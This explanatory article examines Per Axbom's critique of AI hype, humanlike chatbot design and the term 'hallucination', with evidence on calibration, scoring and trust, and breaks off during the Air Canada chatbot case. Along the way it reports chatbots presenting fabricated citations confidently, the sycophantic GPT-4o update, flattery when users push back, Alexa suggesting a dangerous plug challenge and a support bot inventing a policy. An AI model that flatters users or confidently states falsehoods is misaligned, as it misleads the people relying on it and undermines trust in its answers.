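# Per Axbom's critique of AI hype and humanlike language

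## Per Axbom and his case against inflated AI claims

Per Axbom is a Swedish writer, designer and teacher who works on digital ethics, the practice of finding and reducing the harm that digital products do. Since early 2023 he has argued that technology companies oversell artificial intelligence (AI), and that their words and design choices hide the people who build the software and profit from it. He calls himself "a critic of AI hype" on the page that collects his texts on the subject. AI hype consists of claims about the benefits or dangers of AI products, or about their future, that go beyond the evidence.

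Axbom was born in Liberia. In 1984 he steered a drawing robot with a school computer in Saudi Arabia, and a couple of years later he programmed games in Tanzania. He trained in communication science and has worked with the web since the mid-1990s. He runs a consultancy and Dataskuggan, a think-tank on digital ethics, and teaches a course on ethics in design at Nackademin, a vocational college. Many of his clients are in health care. From 2013 to 2017 he led the user-experience design of Sweden's first national platform for cognitive behavioural therapy. Over the next five years his assignments included research and design for chatbots, a kind of product he now criticises.

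Axbom's writing on AI builds on *The Elements of Digital Ethics*, a chart of 32 kinds of harm that he published in 2021. In March 2023 he published a long essay, *AI responsibility in a hyped-up world*. On 2 June 2023 Axbom (2023) released *The Elements of AI Ethics*, a chart of harms from AI. The same month he published the second version of his drawing *If a Hammer Was Like AI*, in which the hammer tends to miss the nail and may give away other customers' blueprints. In October 2023 he drew a diagram of responsibility and impact in AI development, showing who finances and builds the systems, who gains from them and who has no voice. On 15 April 2024 he announced the release of a worksheet for organisations that want to test AI tools. In 2026 he turned his charts into *Axbom's Playing Cards*, with one deck on the harms of the "AI ecosystem", and published *The trauma of AI Humanizers*, on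 software that rewrites machine-made text to pass for a person's.

### How a language model produces text

The chatbots in the March 2023 essay (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard) run on large language models. A large language model is a program fitted to large amounts of text that produces new text by computing likely continuations. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and calculates again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the steps:

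P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During training, the developers' software runs existing text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the actual next token more probable. The Swedish researcher Magnus Sahlgren describes the result as "a probability distribution over language". Developers then train the model further on examples of the answers they want. The basic procedure doesn't look up facts. The model gives "Stockholm" a high probability after "The capital of Sweden is" because the training text makes that token likely, and it still produces an answer when the training text has little on a subject.

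Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce differently worded answers. Axbom sees this as a built-in protection against liability. He writes that two people never get the same answer, and asks how anyone can then verify harm. "Never" is too strong, and testers can still check for harm by turning off most of the randomness, or by asking the same question a thousand times and counting the harmful replies.

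In 2023 Axbom could fairly write that makers built these tools to deliver answers that look human, with correctness a separate matter. Makers now train models directly for correctness in mathematics and code. In 2025 developers put much of their computing power into a further training stage, which rewards a model for reaching answers that a program can check. Models trained this way break a problem into intermediate calculations and go back and forth between strategies, according to an account on programmer Simon Willison's blog.

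### The essay of March 2023

Axbom (2023) begins with the term "artificial intelligence". AI became an academic focus in 1956, on the theory that a precise enough description of human intelligence would let someone build a machine to simulate it. Companies now apply the term to computational models that process a lot of information and return a prediction, decision or recommendation. The term evokes science fiction, which helps sales, and has no settled definition, so it is hard for disappointed customers to hold anyone to it. Axbom compares this to selling an abacus as Deep Thought, the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that answers the ultimate question of life. He is right that the term is vague, but it was vague before marketing departments adopted it. Researchers in the 1950s already used it for programs that proved simple theorems or played draughts.

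Axbom's more original point is that when a maker never states what a product is for, nobody can check whether it works, so the maker can more easily evade responsibility for the damage it does. He writes that the companies' intentions are in a black box alongside their computations. He draws this argument from a Google staff meeting about Bard, where an employee asked why search should be the first big application of a model that writes human-sounding text and is poor at facts. The product manager, Jack Krawczyk, answered that "Bard is not search" and described a collaborative service for kick-starting the imagination, but admitted that people would use it for search anyway.

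This goes too far as a claim about measurement. Anyone can test a general-purpose tool without the manufacturer's permission. A hospital, for example, can decide that it wants accurate discharge letters and count the errors. By staying silent, the manufacturer only avoids making a public promise that it could be caught breaking.

Axbom says the label "beta" has a similar effect. It marks a product as unfinished, and the company accepts less responsibility for how well the product performs or whom it hurts. Google kept the label on Gmail from 2004 to 2009, and Axbom finds no limit on how long a company may use it or on how many people. He cites no case in which the label protected a company from a claim, so it is unclear how much legal protection it gives. He contrasts this with ordinary goods. IKEA recalls stuffed animals over loose eyes, and carmakers recall cars over a few screws, often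 before anyone is hurt. In December 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old girl touch a coin to the live prongs of a half-inserted plug, a "challenge" it had retrieved from the web. Amazon said it would fix the problem, and the matter ended there.

News programmes invite independent experts who say that everything is moving very fast and that AI will have changed every business within two years. Axbom writes that these are often the same people who, eight years earlier, promised fleets of self-driving cars within two years. Interviewers seldom ask them to explain why that prediction failed, and he compares their confidence to that of a chatbot.

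For firmer ground he turns to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. He describes its text as a letter; it was a blog post of 27 February 2023 from the agency's advertising staff, as the law firm Cooley reported in *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check in New AI Guidance*. Axbom takes four warnings from it:

1. Companies exaggerate what an AI product can do, for example by claiming that it predicts people's behaviour.
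2. Companies claim that a product with AI beats an equivalent without it, and charge more, without convincing evidence.
3. Companies sell "AI products" that contain no AI. Using AI tools during development does not count.
4. Companies release products without knowing the foreseeable risks. They cannot afterwards blame a supplier, or plead that the technology was a black box they did not know how to test.

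Axbom borrows more than just the list from the FTC. Its staff had already called AI "a marketing term", and *Keep your AI claims in check* opens with the old stories of lifeless things brought to life, which Axbom illustrates with a clip from *Frankenstein*. He adds the argument about purpose and a complaint about chatbots designed to seem human.

### Another name, and a worksheet

Axbom agrees with the linguist Emily M. Bender that there are better names than "AI", and he recommends SALAMI, short for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences. Stefano Quintarelli, a former member of the Italian parliament, coined the term and announced it in November 2019. Axbom likes it because it narrows the subject, is easy to remember and makes certain questions sound absurd, such as whether you can fall in love with a SALAMI or whether it will develop a personality.

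Much of the test's effect comes from the joke. Any question about a sausage sounds silly, whatever the software can do, so the test would make sound claims look as foolish as inflated ones. The new name also didn't fix the problem it was meant to solve. Within a day, a reader of an Italian mailing list, signing as Giacomo (2019), objected that "learning" was still too humanlike and that these systems were ordinary software, bugs included. He kept the acronym and proposed "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences". By July 2023 Axbom himself had conceded that it is hard to discuss the issues without using the companies' vocabulary. He now often puts "AI" in quotation marks.

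Axbom's practical advice has lasted better. He asks leaders to study the tools before their staff depend on them, and to let employees talk safely about the advantages and disadvantages they see. He wants the organisation to write the answers down and revise them regularly. He also worries about confidential data. He cites a doctor who typed a patient's name and diagnosis into ChatGPT to get a letter to an insurer, and his reading list includes a report that more than 4% of employees had put sensitive company data into the tool.

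The AI Trial and Evaluation Worksheet of 2024 turns this into a procedure. Before a trial, the organisation records its goals, the risks, what its people need to learn first and why it wants the trial. Axbom asks for honesty about that reason, since it may be only a sense of urgency. The trial covers up to three activities, each with up to three indicators, such as time saved or errors avoided, and a named person who measures them. The evaluation also covers effects outside the trial, such as extra work for one department when another speeds up, and ends with lists of things to stop, keep and start doing.

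In effect, the customer writes the statement of purpose that the maker left out. Axbom's walkthrough is weak on comparison because it does not include measuring the old way of working before the trial begins. It also records "perceived" costs and benefits, and people can feel they are working faster when they are not.

Axbom's critique is not a case for abstaining from AI. In the text accompanying his 2021 chart, he calls himself "a proponent of responsible innovation" and says he does not oppose digital technology. His March 2023 essay includes snake-oil posters, but in it he also predicts "positive effects and helpful tools".

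### How the case has held up

Axbom argues that AI companies oversell their products, that they and their admirers oversell the technology's future, and that the systems do not think. Each claim needs different evidence.

The enforcement record supports Axbom's criticism of claims about AI products. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases as part of Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and, according to the complaint, never tested whether its chatbot's output matched a lawyer's work. It agreed to pay $193,000. Three other cases concerned schemes that promised easy income from AI-powered online shops; the agency put consumers' losses at at least $25 million in one and more than $15.9 million in another. The fifth case was against Rytr, which sold a tool that wrote customer reviews with invented details.

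The agency kept pursuing inflated AI claims after a change of government. It did take down four years of business guidance posts in March 2025, some of them about AI, according to a *Wired* report that Common Dreams quotes, and BABL AI reports that it later reversed course in a case about AI-written reviews. But the lawyer Madison Fleischaker (2026) writes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that it also opened more than a dozen cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities, many about claims made to other businesses. It resolved another case, against a company called Growth Cave, in January 2026.

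These cases show that false AI claims are common enough to occupy a regulator, but not what share of all AI marketing is false. The defendants in the 2024 sweep are also smaller than the companies in Axbom's essay. They got into trouble because their claims were specific. An investigator can check whether a product writes "perfectly valid legal documents" but not whether it is a "creative friend," which fits Axbom's suspicion that vagueness protects a product's maker.

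The record since 2023 mostly contradicts Axbom's view of AI's future. He had asked for someone to check the forecasters' records. The writer Benjamin Todd did so in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scoring 18 months of AI forecasts and finding that most of the errors were underestimates. The public and the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Only company leaders expected too much, and only by a little. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

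The Remote Labor Index tests something closer to the promises Axbom mocked. It gives real paid freelance projects to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The television experts' two-year deadline passed in March 2025, so on this measure Axbom was right to doubt their date, but anyone who relied on that doubt to predict the following twenty months would have been badly wrong.

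Predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting its effect on society, though, and Axbom's experts were predicting the effect. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the evidence already refutes the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI reaches some threshold of ability. They base this on software engineering, which is unusually exposed to AI and has few regulatory barriers. A critic of hype can accept everything AI has been shown to do and still dispute what the experts say AI will do to a business.

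Whether AI systems think depends on what "think" means, and Axbom switches between thinking, being aware and having sensations without distinguishing them. If thinking means working through a problem in steps and arriving at a correct answer, his 2023 verdict that the products were "very far" from it no longer holds. If it means having experiences, neither a system's completion of a freelance project to a professional standard nor his observation that the machinery is numerical settles the question.

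The parts of his case that depend on the software being weak have aged worst. These include the abacus and the caption on the 2023 hammer about "elaborate structures that don't hold up to scrutiny", which still describes some output but no longer works as a general description. His demands on the makers hardly depend on capability. Whether a product fails at 97% of freelance projects or at 59%, the company should say what it is for, show evidence for its claims and know the risks before release. Businesses have more reason to ask for this when they trust a tool with more work. The worksheet remains useful for the same reason, provided its users repeat the exercise. An organisation that ran its trial in April 2024 and filed the result is relying on a test of software that its suppliers have long since replaced.

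## Hallucination and other words that make software sound human

Software can seem human because of how people write about it or how its maker built it. A journalist who writes that a chatbot "thinks" or "hallucinates" is using anthropomorphic language, words that ascribe human states or acts to a machine. A company that gives its chatbot apologies, emojis or the word "I" is practising anthropomorphic design. Editors can correct the language but not the design, which only the company can change. Axbom criticises both. When Axbom (2023) announced the podcast version of his March essay, he listed the dangers of humanising software through design as its first topic.

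### Emojis, confidence and apologies

Microsoft's Bing chatbot sprinkled its answers with emojis in early 2023. Axbom writes that someone at the company, not the chatbot, decided on this. ChatGPT presented right and wrong answers in the same assured tone, cited works that did not exist and attributed opinions to people who had never expressed them. When a user pointed out an error, it printed an apology and could then immediately give another wrong answer. Axbom treats the tone and the apology as OpenAI's decisions. He writes that the company "wants the user to form an emotional connection to an inanimate object". He compares this to a magician's misdirection, because people marvel at the effect and don't ask about the mechanics. Axbom (2026) quoted the passage again in January 2026, with approval.

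The behaviour he described has persisted in newer products. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) suggested that most users would recognise the chatbot that admits an error and then makes another. It also reported a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group staff tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more flattery and other kinds of persuasion the replies contained. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, since only a moral agent can make a serious one.

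"Decided" needs qualifying, though, because developers shape a chatbot's sentences only indirectly. They collect example answers, score candidate replies and adjust the model towards the replies that score well, which can produce traits that nobody intended. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it flatter users, and withdrew it within days. The company traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nobody had asked for flattery, but OpenAI chose the signal, released the update and was able to withdraw it. That is enough control to support Axbom's argument about responsibility. It doesn't establish the motive he names, because a company that only trained for high ratings would produce much the same apologetic chatbot.

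OpenAI's own figures support Axbom's point about the assured tone. In its technical report on GPT-4, published in the same month as his essay, the company used multiple-choice questions to compare the model before and after its training as an assistant. Before that training, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely. About 80% of the answers to which it gave an 80% probability were right, for example. The training made the probabilities a worse guide to whether an answer was right, increasing the average gap between probability and accuracy from under one percentage point to about seven.

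### Computation over truth

Axbom (2023) explained the false answers themselves with a communication model for AI tools, published in May 2023. The diagram follows an exchange from a person's question to what the person does with the answer. He calls this person the operator, to stress that a human controls the interaction. The operator arrives with expectations and an intent, which they put into words. The software computes a response from patterns in its training material and presents it in a form that the maker chose. The operator then has to judge whether the answer is relevant and credible.

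Axbom labels one part of the middle stage "Computation (over truth)". A language model calculates likely continuations, so even if its developers gave it nothing but factual texts, it could combine them into sentences that are probable and false. A toy example shows how. Take three true sentences as the whole training text: "Stockholm is in Sweden", "Oslo is in Norway" and "Bergen is in Norway". Let a very crude model pick the first word at random from the three cities and choose the country by looking only at the words "is in". Norway follows those words in two cases out of three, so:

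P("Stockholm is in Norway") = 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9

P("Stockholm is in Sweden") = 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

The false sentence is twice as likely as the true one. Across all three cities, four in nine sentences are false, although the training text contains no errors. A real model uses all the preceding text and gets Stockholm right, but it has the same difficulty with facts that its training text mentions once or not at all.

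The model's training text also contained mistakes, but Axbom says these are not the main reason for wrong answers. His claim that there is "no active check" on truth is less reliable. It fairly described the basic procedure, but many products now search the web or run code before they answer.

The maker decides how the tool presents its response. Axbom would like the tool to show how well an answer fits the statistical model, but he finds that makers rarely offer this. He argues that a maker who wants to hide that the product is a machine also has to hide whatever would remind the operator of it.

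### The argument over "hallucination"

Axbom criticises the word "hallucination", the common term for false or invented output that a language model presents as fact, in his shorter pieces. The word does not appear in the March essay or the communication model. In a post on the social network Mastodon, he found it strange that people say a computer "perfectly following its programming" is hallucinating because they dislike the output. He wrote that unwanted output can only result from bad programming or a failure to tell users how the software works. He then imagined the Mad Hatter from *Alice in Wonderland* cross-examining ChatGPT about its apologies. The Hatter insists that a mistake requires defective judgement or carelessness, and that the program has only followed its rules. ChatGPT ends up apologising in a loop for having made a mistake. In a November 2023 slide from *AI and Humans*,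 Axbom (2023) has manufacturers say that the machine is at fault because "it's 'hallucinating'". The slide illustrates what he calls accountability projection, the shifting of blame onto the tool.

These remarks are brief, but other critics have explained the reasoning. United Nations University objects that "hallucination" implies perception. People who hallucinate have a sensory experience of something that isn't there, whereas a language model perceives nothing. Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo add that the term may stigmatise, according to Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. They prefer labels such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization", which describe the error.

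But "hallucination" is an established technical term. Von Csefalvay, in *Just noise in the neurons*, traces it to a paper from 2000 about software that deliberately invented plausible detail for blurred images of faces. Researchers in machine translation and summarising later used the word for content that the source text does not support. This meaning is precise enough to test, and it covers even a true sentence if the program added it to the summary. Computers have had "memory" for decades, and few people think this means they remember as humans do. Glassner, in *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, accepts the technical use and objects only to how the press and marketing departments use the word. The point about perception is correct, but it is a weak objection to the term unless readers come to believe that chatbots see things.

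Glassner's more serious complaint is that saying a chatbot sometimes hallucinates makes a false answer look like a departure from how it normally works, when the same calculation produces the true answers too. He compares this to a man who eats only pancakes telling people that he sometimes eats pancakes. In a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy likewise says that "hallucination is all LLMs do" and that people apply the word only when the result is false. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* also says that every word from a language model is a hallucination, but still prefers the term because it means an experience that someone wrongly takes to be real. It compares the model to someone who constantly hallucinates oases in a desert that happens to contain some real ones.

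Emily Bender goes further, saying in an Associated Press report republished by Fortune (2023) that when a model's text happens to be correct, "that is by chance". Research on how models work internally contradicts this. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happens inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku when a user asks which sport a person plays. By default, a group of internal features pushes the model towards declining to answer. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress the refusal, but an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", does not. When the researchers artificially activated these "known answer" features, the model stated that Batkin plays chess. Javier Ferrando and colleagues had found similar signals in Google's Gemma models in 2024, and could also turn refusals into invented answers.

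Glassner and Karpathy are right that a chatbot produces true and false answers by the same mechanism, and that no separate fault switches on when it invents something. But the mechanism is often in a different state when the answer is false. Doctors can tell a healthy heartbeat from an irregular one even though both come from the same tissue, and developers may likewise still have something to detect or repair.

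The last complaint, and the closest to Axbom's politics, is that "hallucination" makes a product defect sound like a quirk. The computer scientist Mary Shaw, quoted in *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, calls the fashion for the word "appalling" because it spins errors as idiosyncrasies of the system. Axbom says it makes bad programming undetectable, to the delight of whoever is accountable for it. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that makers could do more to limit false output but were putting speed and scale first, and companies in that position benefit from a word that makes errors sound like an illness.

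Not all humanlike words are so gentle. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Willison agrees that the models have no intentions but still defends "lie", because people have learned from science fiction that computers are always right and need a blunt warning. Human terms can also help people predict what the software will do. Goedecke points out that developers train assistants to behave like a person in conversation, so human terms often describe their behaviour better than talk of token prediction does. For example, anyone who expects a chatbot to "try to please" will correctly expect it to flatter them.

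Axbom conceded in July 2023 that language that makes software sound human is hard to avoid, and Axbom's own writing contains examples. The March essay says that ChatGPT "begs forgiveness" and can "completely change its mind", and the communication model says that language models "aim to imitate human language". The trouble with "hallucinate" is that it makes errors sound excusable, and a plainer word such as "glitch" would do the same without sounding human.

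### Why models produce false statements

In September 2025 Adam Kalai and three co-authors, two of them colleagues at OpenAI, published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They keep the word but acknowledge that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". Their explanation covers both training and tests.

The paper's part about training compares writing statements with sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. A model that wrote only valid statements could also do the sorting, because one could check which statements it gives a high probability. Writing without errors is therefore at least as hard as sorting without errors, and the paper proves that the rate of false output is at least about twice the rate of sorting mistakes, minus some correction terms. Sorting is easy for spelling, which has patterns, but birthdays have none, so a model can't work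 out one that rarely appears in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even when the training text is free of errors, as Axbom said in May 2023.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and developers compete on these scores. The paper proposes to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a chance p of being right, the expected score of a guess is then

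p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is right half the time loses a point on average with each guess.

OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

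The paper supports much of Axbom's critique. It treats false output as ordinary statistical error and finds that it persists because of how people choose to score the models. But Axbom's two causes, bad programming and poor communication, don't explain every false answer. Some facts appear too rarely in the training text for better programming to prevent errors about them. The paper also argues that false answers are avoidable because a model can decline to answer, which is hard to reconcile with the view that chatbots only ever make things up. And it spreads the blame over everyone who writes and uses the tests, which is convenient for OpenAI because the defect is in its own product. OpenAI could have trained its models to decline more often before the tests changed, as it did with the newer model.

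Velldal, an expert interviewed in Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, expects an "I don't know" option to reduce false answers, but finds it much harder to see how it would work for essays and summaries. A model can't withhold a summary of forty claims just because three are uncertain.

### Error, fabrication, confabulation or bullshit

"Error" is the plainest substitute. People already use it for calculators, and it doesn't imply that the software has a mind. But it also doesn't convey how convincing the false output is. A well-formatted reference to a book that doesn't exist fools people in a way that a misspelling does not.

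"Fabrication" conveys that something was made up, but it also suggests intent. University of Sussex's *Fakery, Fallacy and Faults, but the AI is no Fraud* (2024) describes an author who at first preferred "hallucination" because hallucinations are involuntary, then gave up that word too because the software doesn't think.

Neurologists use "confabulation" for patients who fill gaps in memory with false recollections without meaning to deceive. It is the closest medical term to what happens when a model completes a biography that barely appears in its training data. But the word still implies a person who believes the story, and von Csefalvay considers it at least as bad as "hallucination".

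The case for "bullshit" rests on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that ChatGPT produces convincing text without trying to represent the world, and so is bullshitting even when its statements are true. The word therefore avoids Glassner's pancake problem. But not caring is also an attitude, and the article qualifies its claim with "to the extent that ChatGPT intends to do anything". The description has also become outdated since developers began rewarding models for correct answers.

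Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, judge "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshitting" as metaphors, by whether they help people understand the software, and criticise all three. Their title uses "mistakes", which Axbom's Mad Hatter would also object to. No single noun will satisfy everyone, and a writer seldom needs one. "The chatbot's answer cited a court case that does not exist" is more informative than any of these words.

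### Rewriting a headline

In April 2025 a user of Cursor, a program for writing code, asked its support service why he was logged out whenever he switched computers. The reply, which freeCodeCamp quotes, cited a nonexistent rule of one device per subscription. A news report might have read, "Cursor's AI support agent hallucinated a one-device policy." A writer can put the people involved back into that sentence in four steps.

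1. Replace the verb. "Cursor's AI support agent sent a customer a false statement about a one-device policy." The reader now learns that the statement was false, but the software is still the only actor.
2. Replace the job title. "A language model that answers Cursor's support e-mails sent a customer a false statement." "Agent" had suggested an employee.
3. Name whoever put it there. "Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, used a language model to answer support e-mails, and one reply cited a policy that did not exist."
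4. Add the decisions that mattered. "Anysphere used a language model to answer support e-mails under the name Sam. One reply cited a policy that did not exist."

The name Sam is anthropomorphic design, and the original headline had no room for it. The last step also requires the reporter to find out whether an employee checked the replies and which company supplied the model. But the final version has nearly three times as many words as the original headline.

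Rewriting can also add accusations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a machine-written page, applies a similar procedure to OpenAI's paper of the same name. The paper says language models produce "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", while one rewritten version says engineers at AI companies release the models "knowing these architectures inherently produce high-probability falsehoods". That may be true, but a claim about what the engineers knew needs its own evidence.

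### Does humanlike wording change trust?

Critics of humanlike language usually assume that it makes people trust the software more. Nanna Inie, Stefania Druga, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender tested this in 2024 with 954 participants. They described fictitious AI products in either humanlike or plain terms, assigned the wording at random and asked which product people would trust. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the products with humanlike descriptions. The kind of product made more difference than the language alone. The result deserves extra weight because Bender is a leading critic of such language. But the study tested only a single reading of a short description, so it can't rule out an effect from years of headlines.

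In a 2020 study described by Stanford HAI, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues tested how the labels designers attach to chatbots affect users. They had 260 people plan a trip with what they took to be a chatbot. Some participants first read a metaphor that signalled high competence, such as a trained professional, and others read one that signalled low competence, such as a toddler. Hidden human operators wrote the replies without knowing which description each participant had read. The service was equally good, but people rated it better and were more willing to use it again after the modest description. In a follow-up, the impressive descriptions attracted more people to try the system. A company that oversells its chatbot may therefore win customers and then disappoint them.

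The evidence that design has an effect is somewhat stronger. Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 Americans answers from a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system", in text alone or in text with a voice. Participants rated the information as more accurate when they also heard it. Using "I" also raised the accuracy ratings and lowered the perceived risk, but only for one of the topics.

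An experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) suggests that humanlike wording can sometimes help users. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictitious AI search engine. When its answers opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. *Walkthrough of Anthropomorphic Features in AI Assistant Tools* (2025) discusses when designers should remove humanlike features and when they should instead teach users about the software's limits. In Kim's experiment, a humanlike phrase alerted users to those limits. Axbom complained that ChatGPT sounded sure of itself without revealing its weaknesses, and first-person wording was the most effective remedy for this problem in the experiment.

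## How humanlike framing affects who is held responsible

Axbom uses the term "accountability projection" for when makers and deployers of AI shift the blame for harm onto the tool itself. In *The Elements of AI Ethics*, he takes the word "projection" from psychology, where it means attributing one's own faults to someone else. He asks readers to imagine a washing machine that shrinks all their clothes and a manufacturer that refuses to take responsibility, saying the machine has a "mind of its own". He thinks the way people talk about AI gives its makers this kind of "get-out-of-jail free card".

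Axbom calls projecting accountability "very similar" to moral outsourcing. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who used to lead Twitter's machine learning ethics team, coined that term for makers who treat moral decisions as if the machine had made them. She has remarked that nobody talks about a racist toaster or a sexist laptop. Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants. A manager who says the software chose the shortlist is outsourcing a decision. If a rejected applicant then shows that the software marks women down, and the employer blames the algorithm, the employer is projecting accountability. Axbom writes in the text accompanying his hammer poster that he chose his own term to stress the "very real accountability" that comes with making a product. The two terms overlap so much that either would fit most cases.

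### The argument step by step

Axbom never lists his premises, but his texts from 2023 contain four claims that build on one another:

1. People design the system, including its manner.
2. A humanlike manner makes the system look like the author of what it produces.
3. Blame then moves from the maker to the machine, or to the person using it.
4. The maker gains, because it avoids claims and because users become attached to the product.

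The claim about design holds if "design" includes training that shapes a chatbot's tone only indirectly. To support the claim about authorship, Axbom cites a journalist who reported that Microsoft's chatbot had urged him to leave his wife. Axbom thought the journalist's description of his own reactions strengthened the illusion of a conscious machine. This is one reader's impression of one article, and experiments would be needed to show whether such impressions change whom people blame.

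Axbom also believes that companies intend all this, not just that they benefit from it. Under the heading "Deception by design", he writes that makers "consciously" build many tools to give the illusion of a partner that thinks or feels remorse. As evidence, he argues in his March 2023 essay that the people who build the tools know a great deal about psychology, linguistics and behavioural economics, so the form of the answers is "far from a coincidence". He cites no internal document or former employee. His inference is plausible for a friendly tone, since friendly products sell. It is much weaker for the escape from liability, because a company can want a likeable chatbot without thinking about lawsuits.

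His evidence that makers profit from users' attachment was also weak in 2023. He linked to news reports about a man who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot, and about an eating disorder helpline that switched off its chatbot because it gave harmful replies. Both suggest that people take chatbots seriously, but neither shows anyone making money from it. Better evidence came in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT and users protested that they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. The attachment clearly had commercial value, but OpenAI probably hadn't planned carefully for it, since the company removed the model overnight.

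### Alexa and the product recall

Axbom's main real-world example is the coin-and-plug "challenge" that Alexa suggested in December 2021 to a girl and her mother, who were bored indoors and had asked for things to do. Alexa had earlier suggested rolling around on the floor while holding a shoe against one foot. When it suggested the plug challenge, the mother shouted "No Alexa! No!", and nobody was hurt.

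Axbom explains that the software did not evaluate what it found online, but that listeners naturally assume a well-known company has checked what its product tells a child. A screenshot published at the time shows the reply began, "Here's something I found on the web." That sentence presents "I" as the finder and the web as the source, and it does not mention Amazon.

Axbom's comparison with recalls of toys and cars is a little unfair to Amazon. IKEA has to recall a stuffed animal because the toy is in a customer's home, whereas Amazon can change Alexa for everyone at once. But a recall also brings a public notice, and often an authority that can order it and check that the maker has dealt with the defect. Axbom is right that a promise to fix something provides none of these. But humanlike framing had little to do with this, since Amazon described Alexa's answer as an error that the company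 had acted quickly to fix and did not claim that Alexa had a mind of its own.

### "Just a tool"

According to a caption in Axbom's poster *If a Hammer Was Like AI*, if the hammer breaks and hurts someone, its maker will blame the hammer's "mind of its own". Yet Axbom drew the poster to answer people who say the opposite, that AI is just a tool and no different from a hammer. He accepts the word "tool" but objects to "just", which he says is there "to shed accountability". Calling the software just a tool shifts blame from its maker to the user, while saying it has a mind of its own shifts blame from the maker to the software.

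He illustrates this with a touchless soap dispenser that doesn't react to dark skin. The manufacturer built it badly. The dispenser itself has no prejudices, and instructing the user won't help.

Blame can fall on the user without any humanlike framing. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over. Axbom calls the user an "operator", which makes this harder to see, because a manufacturer that wanted to blame the user would also stress human control.

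Users are sometimes to blame. Axbom's 2023 diagram of the people involved in AI includes "deceivers", who use it to cheat others out of money. He thinks talk of autonomous machines hides other people in the diagram. Some are powerful: the financial backers, the owners who oversee development, and the engineers and designers who decide how human a tool appears. Others have little power, such as the authors whose work developers use without their knowledge, and the low-paid workers who label and filter content. The framing hides these workers' labor, which deserves credit. Axbom writes that they help to make systems "appear more autonomous than they really are". His March essay mentions Kenyans whom OpenAI paid $2 an hour to go through descriptions of abuse and torture so that its users wouldn't have to see such material.

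The diagram lists the actors but doesn't divide responsibility among them. Ton Zijlstra, a reader, pointed out in November 2023 that the EU's AI Act also covers distributors and people who use the output of someone else's AI. Axbom agreed that these were good points.

### Chatbots in court

The best-known test of the "mind of its own" defence began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

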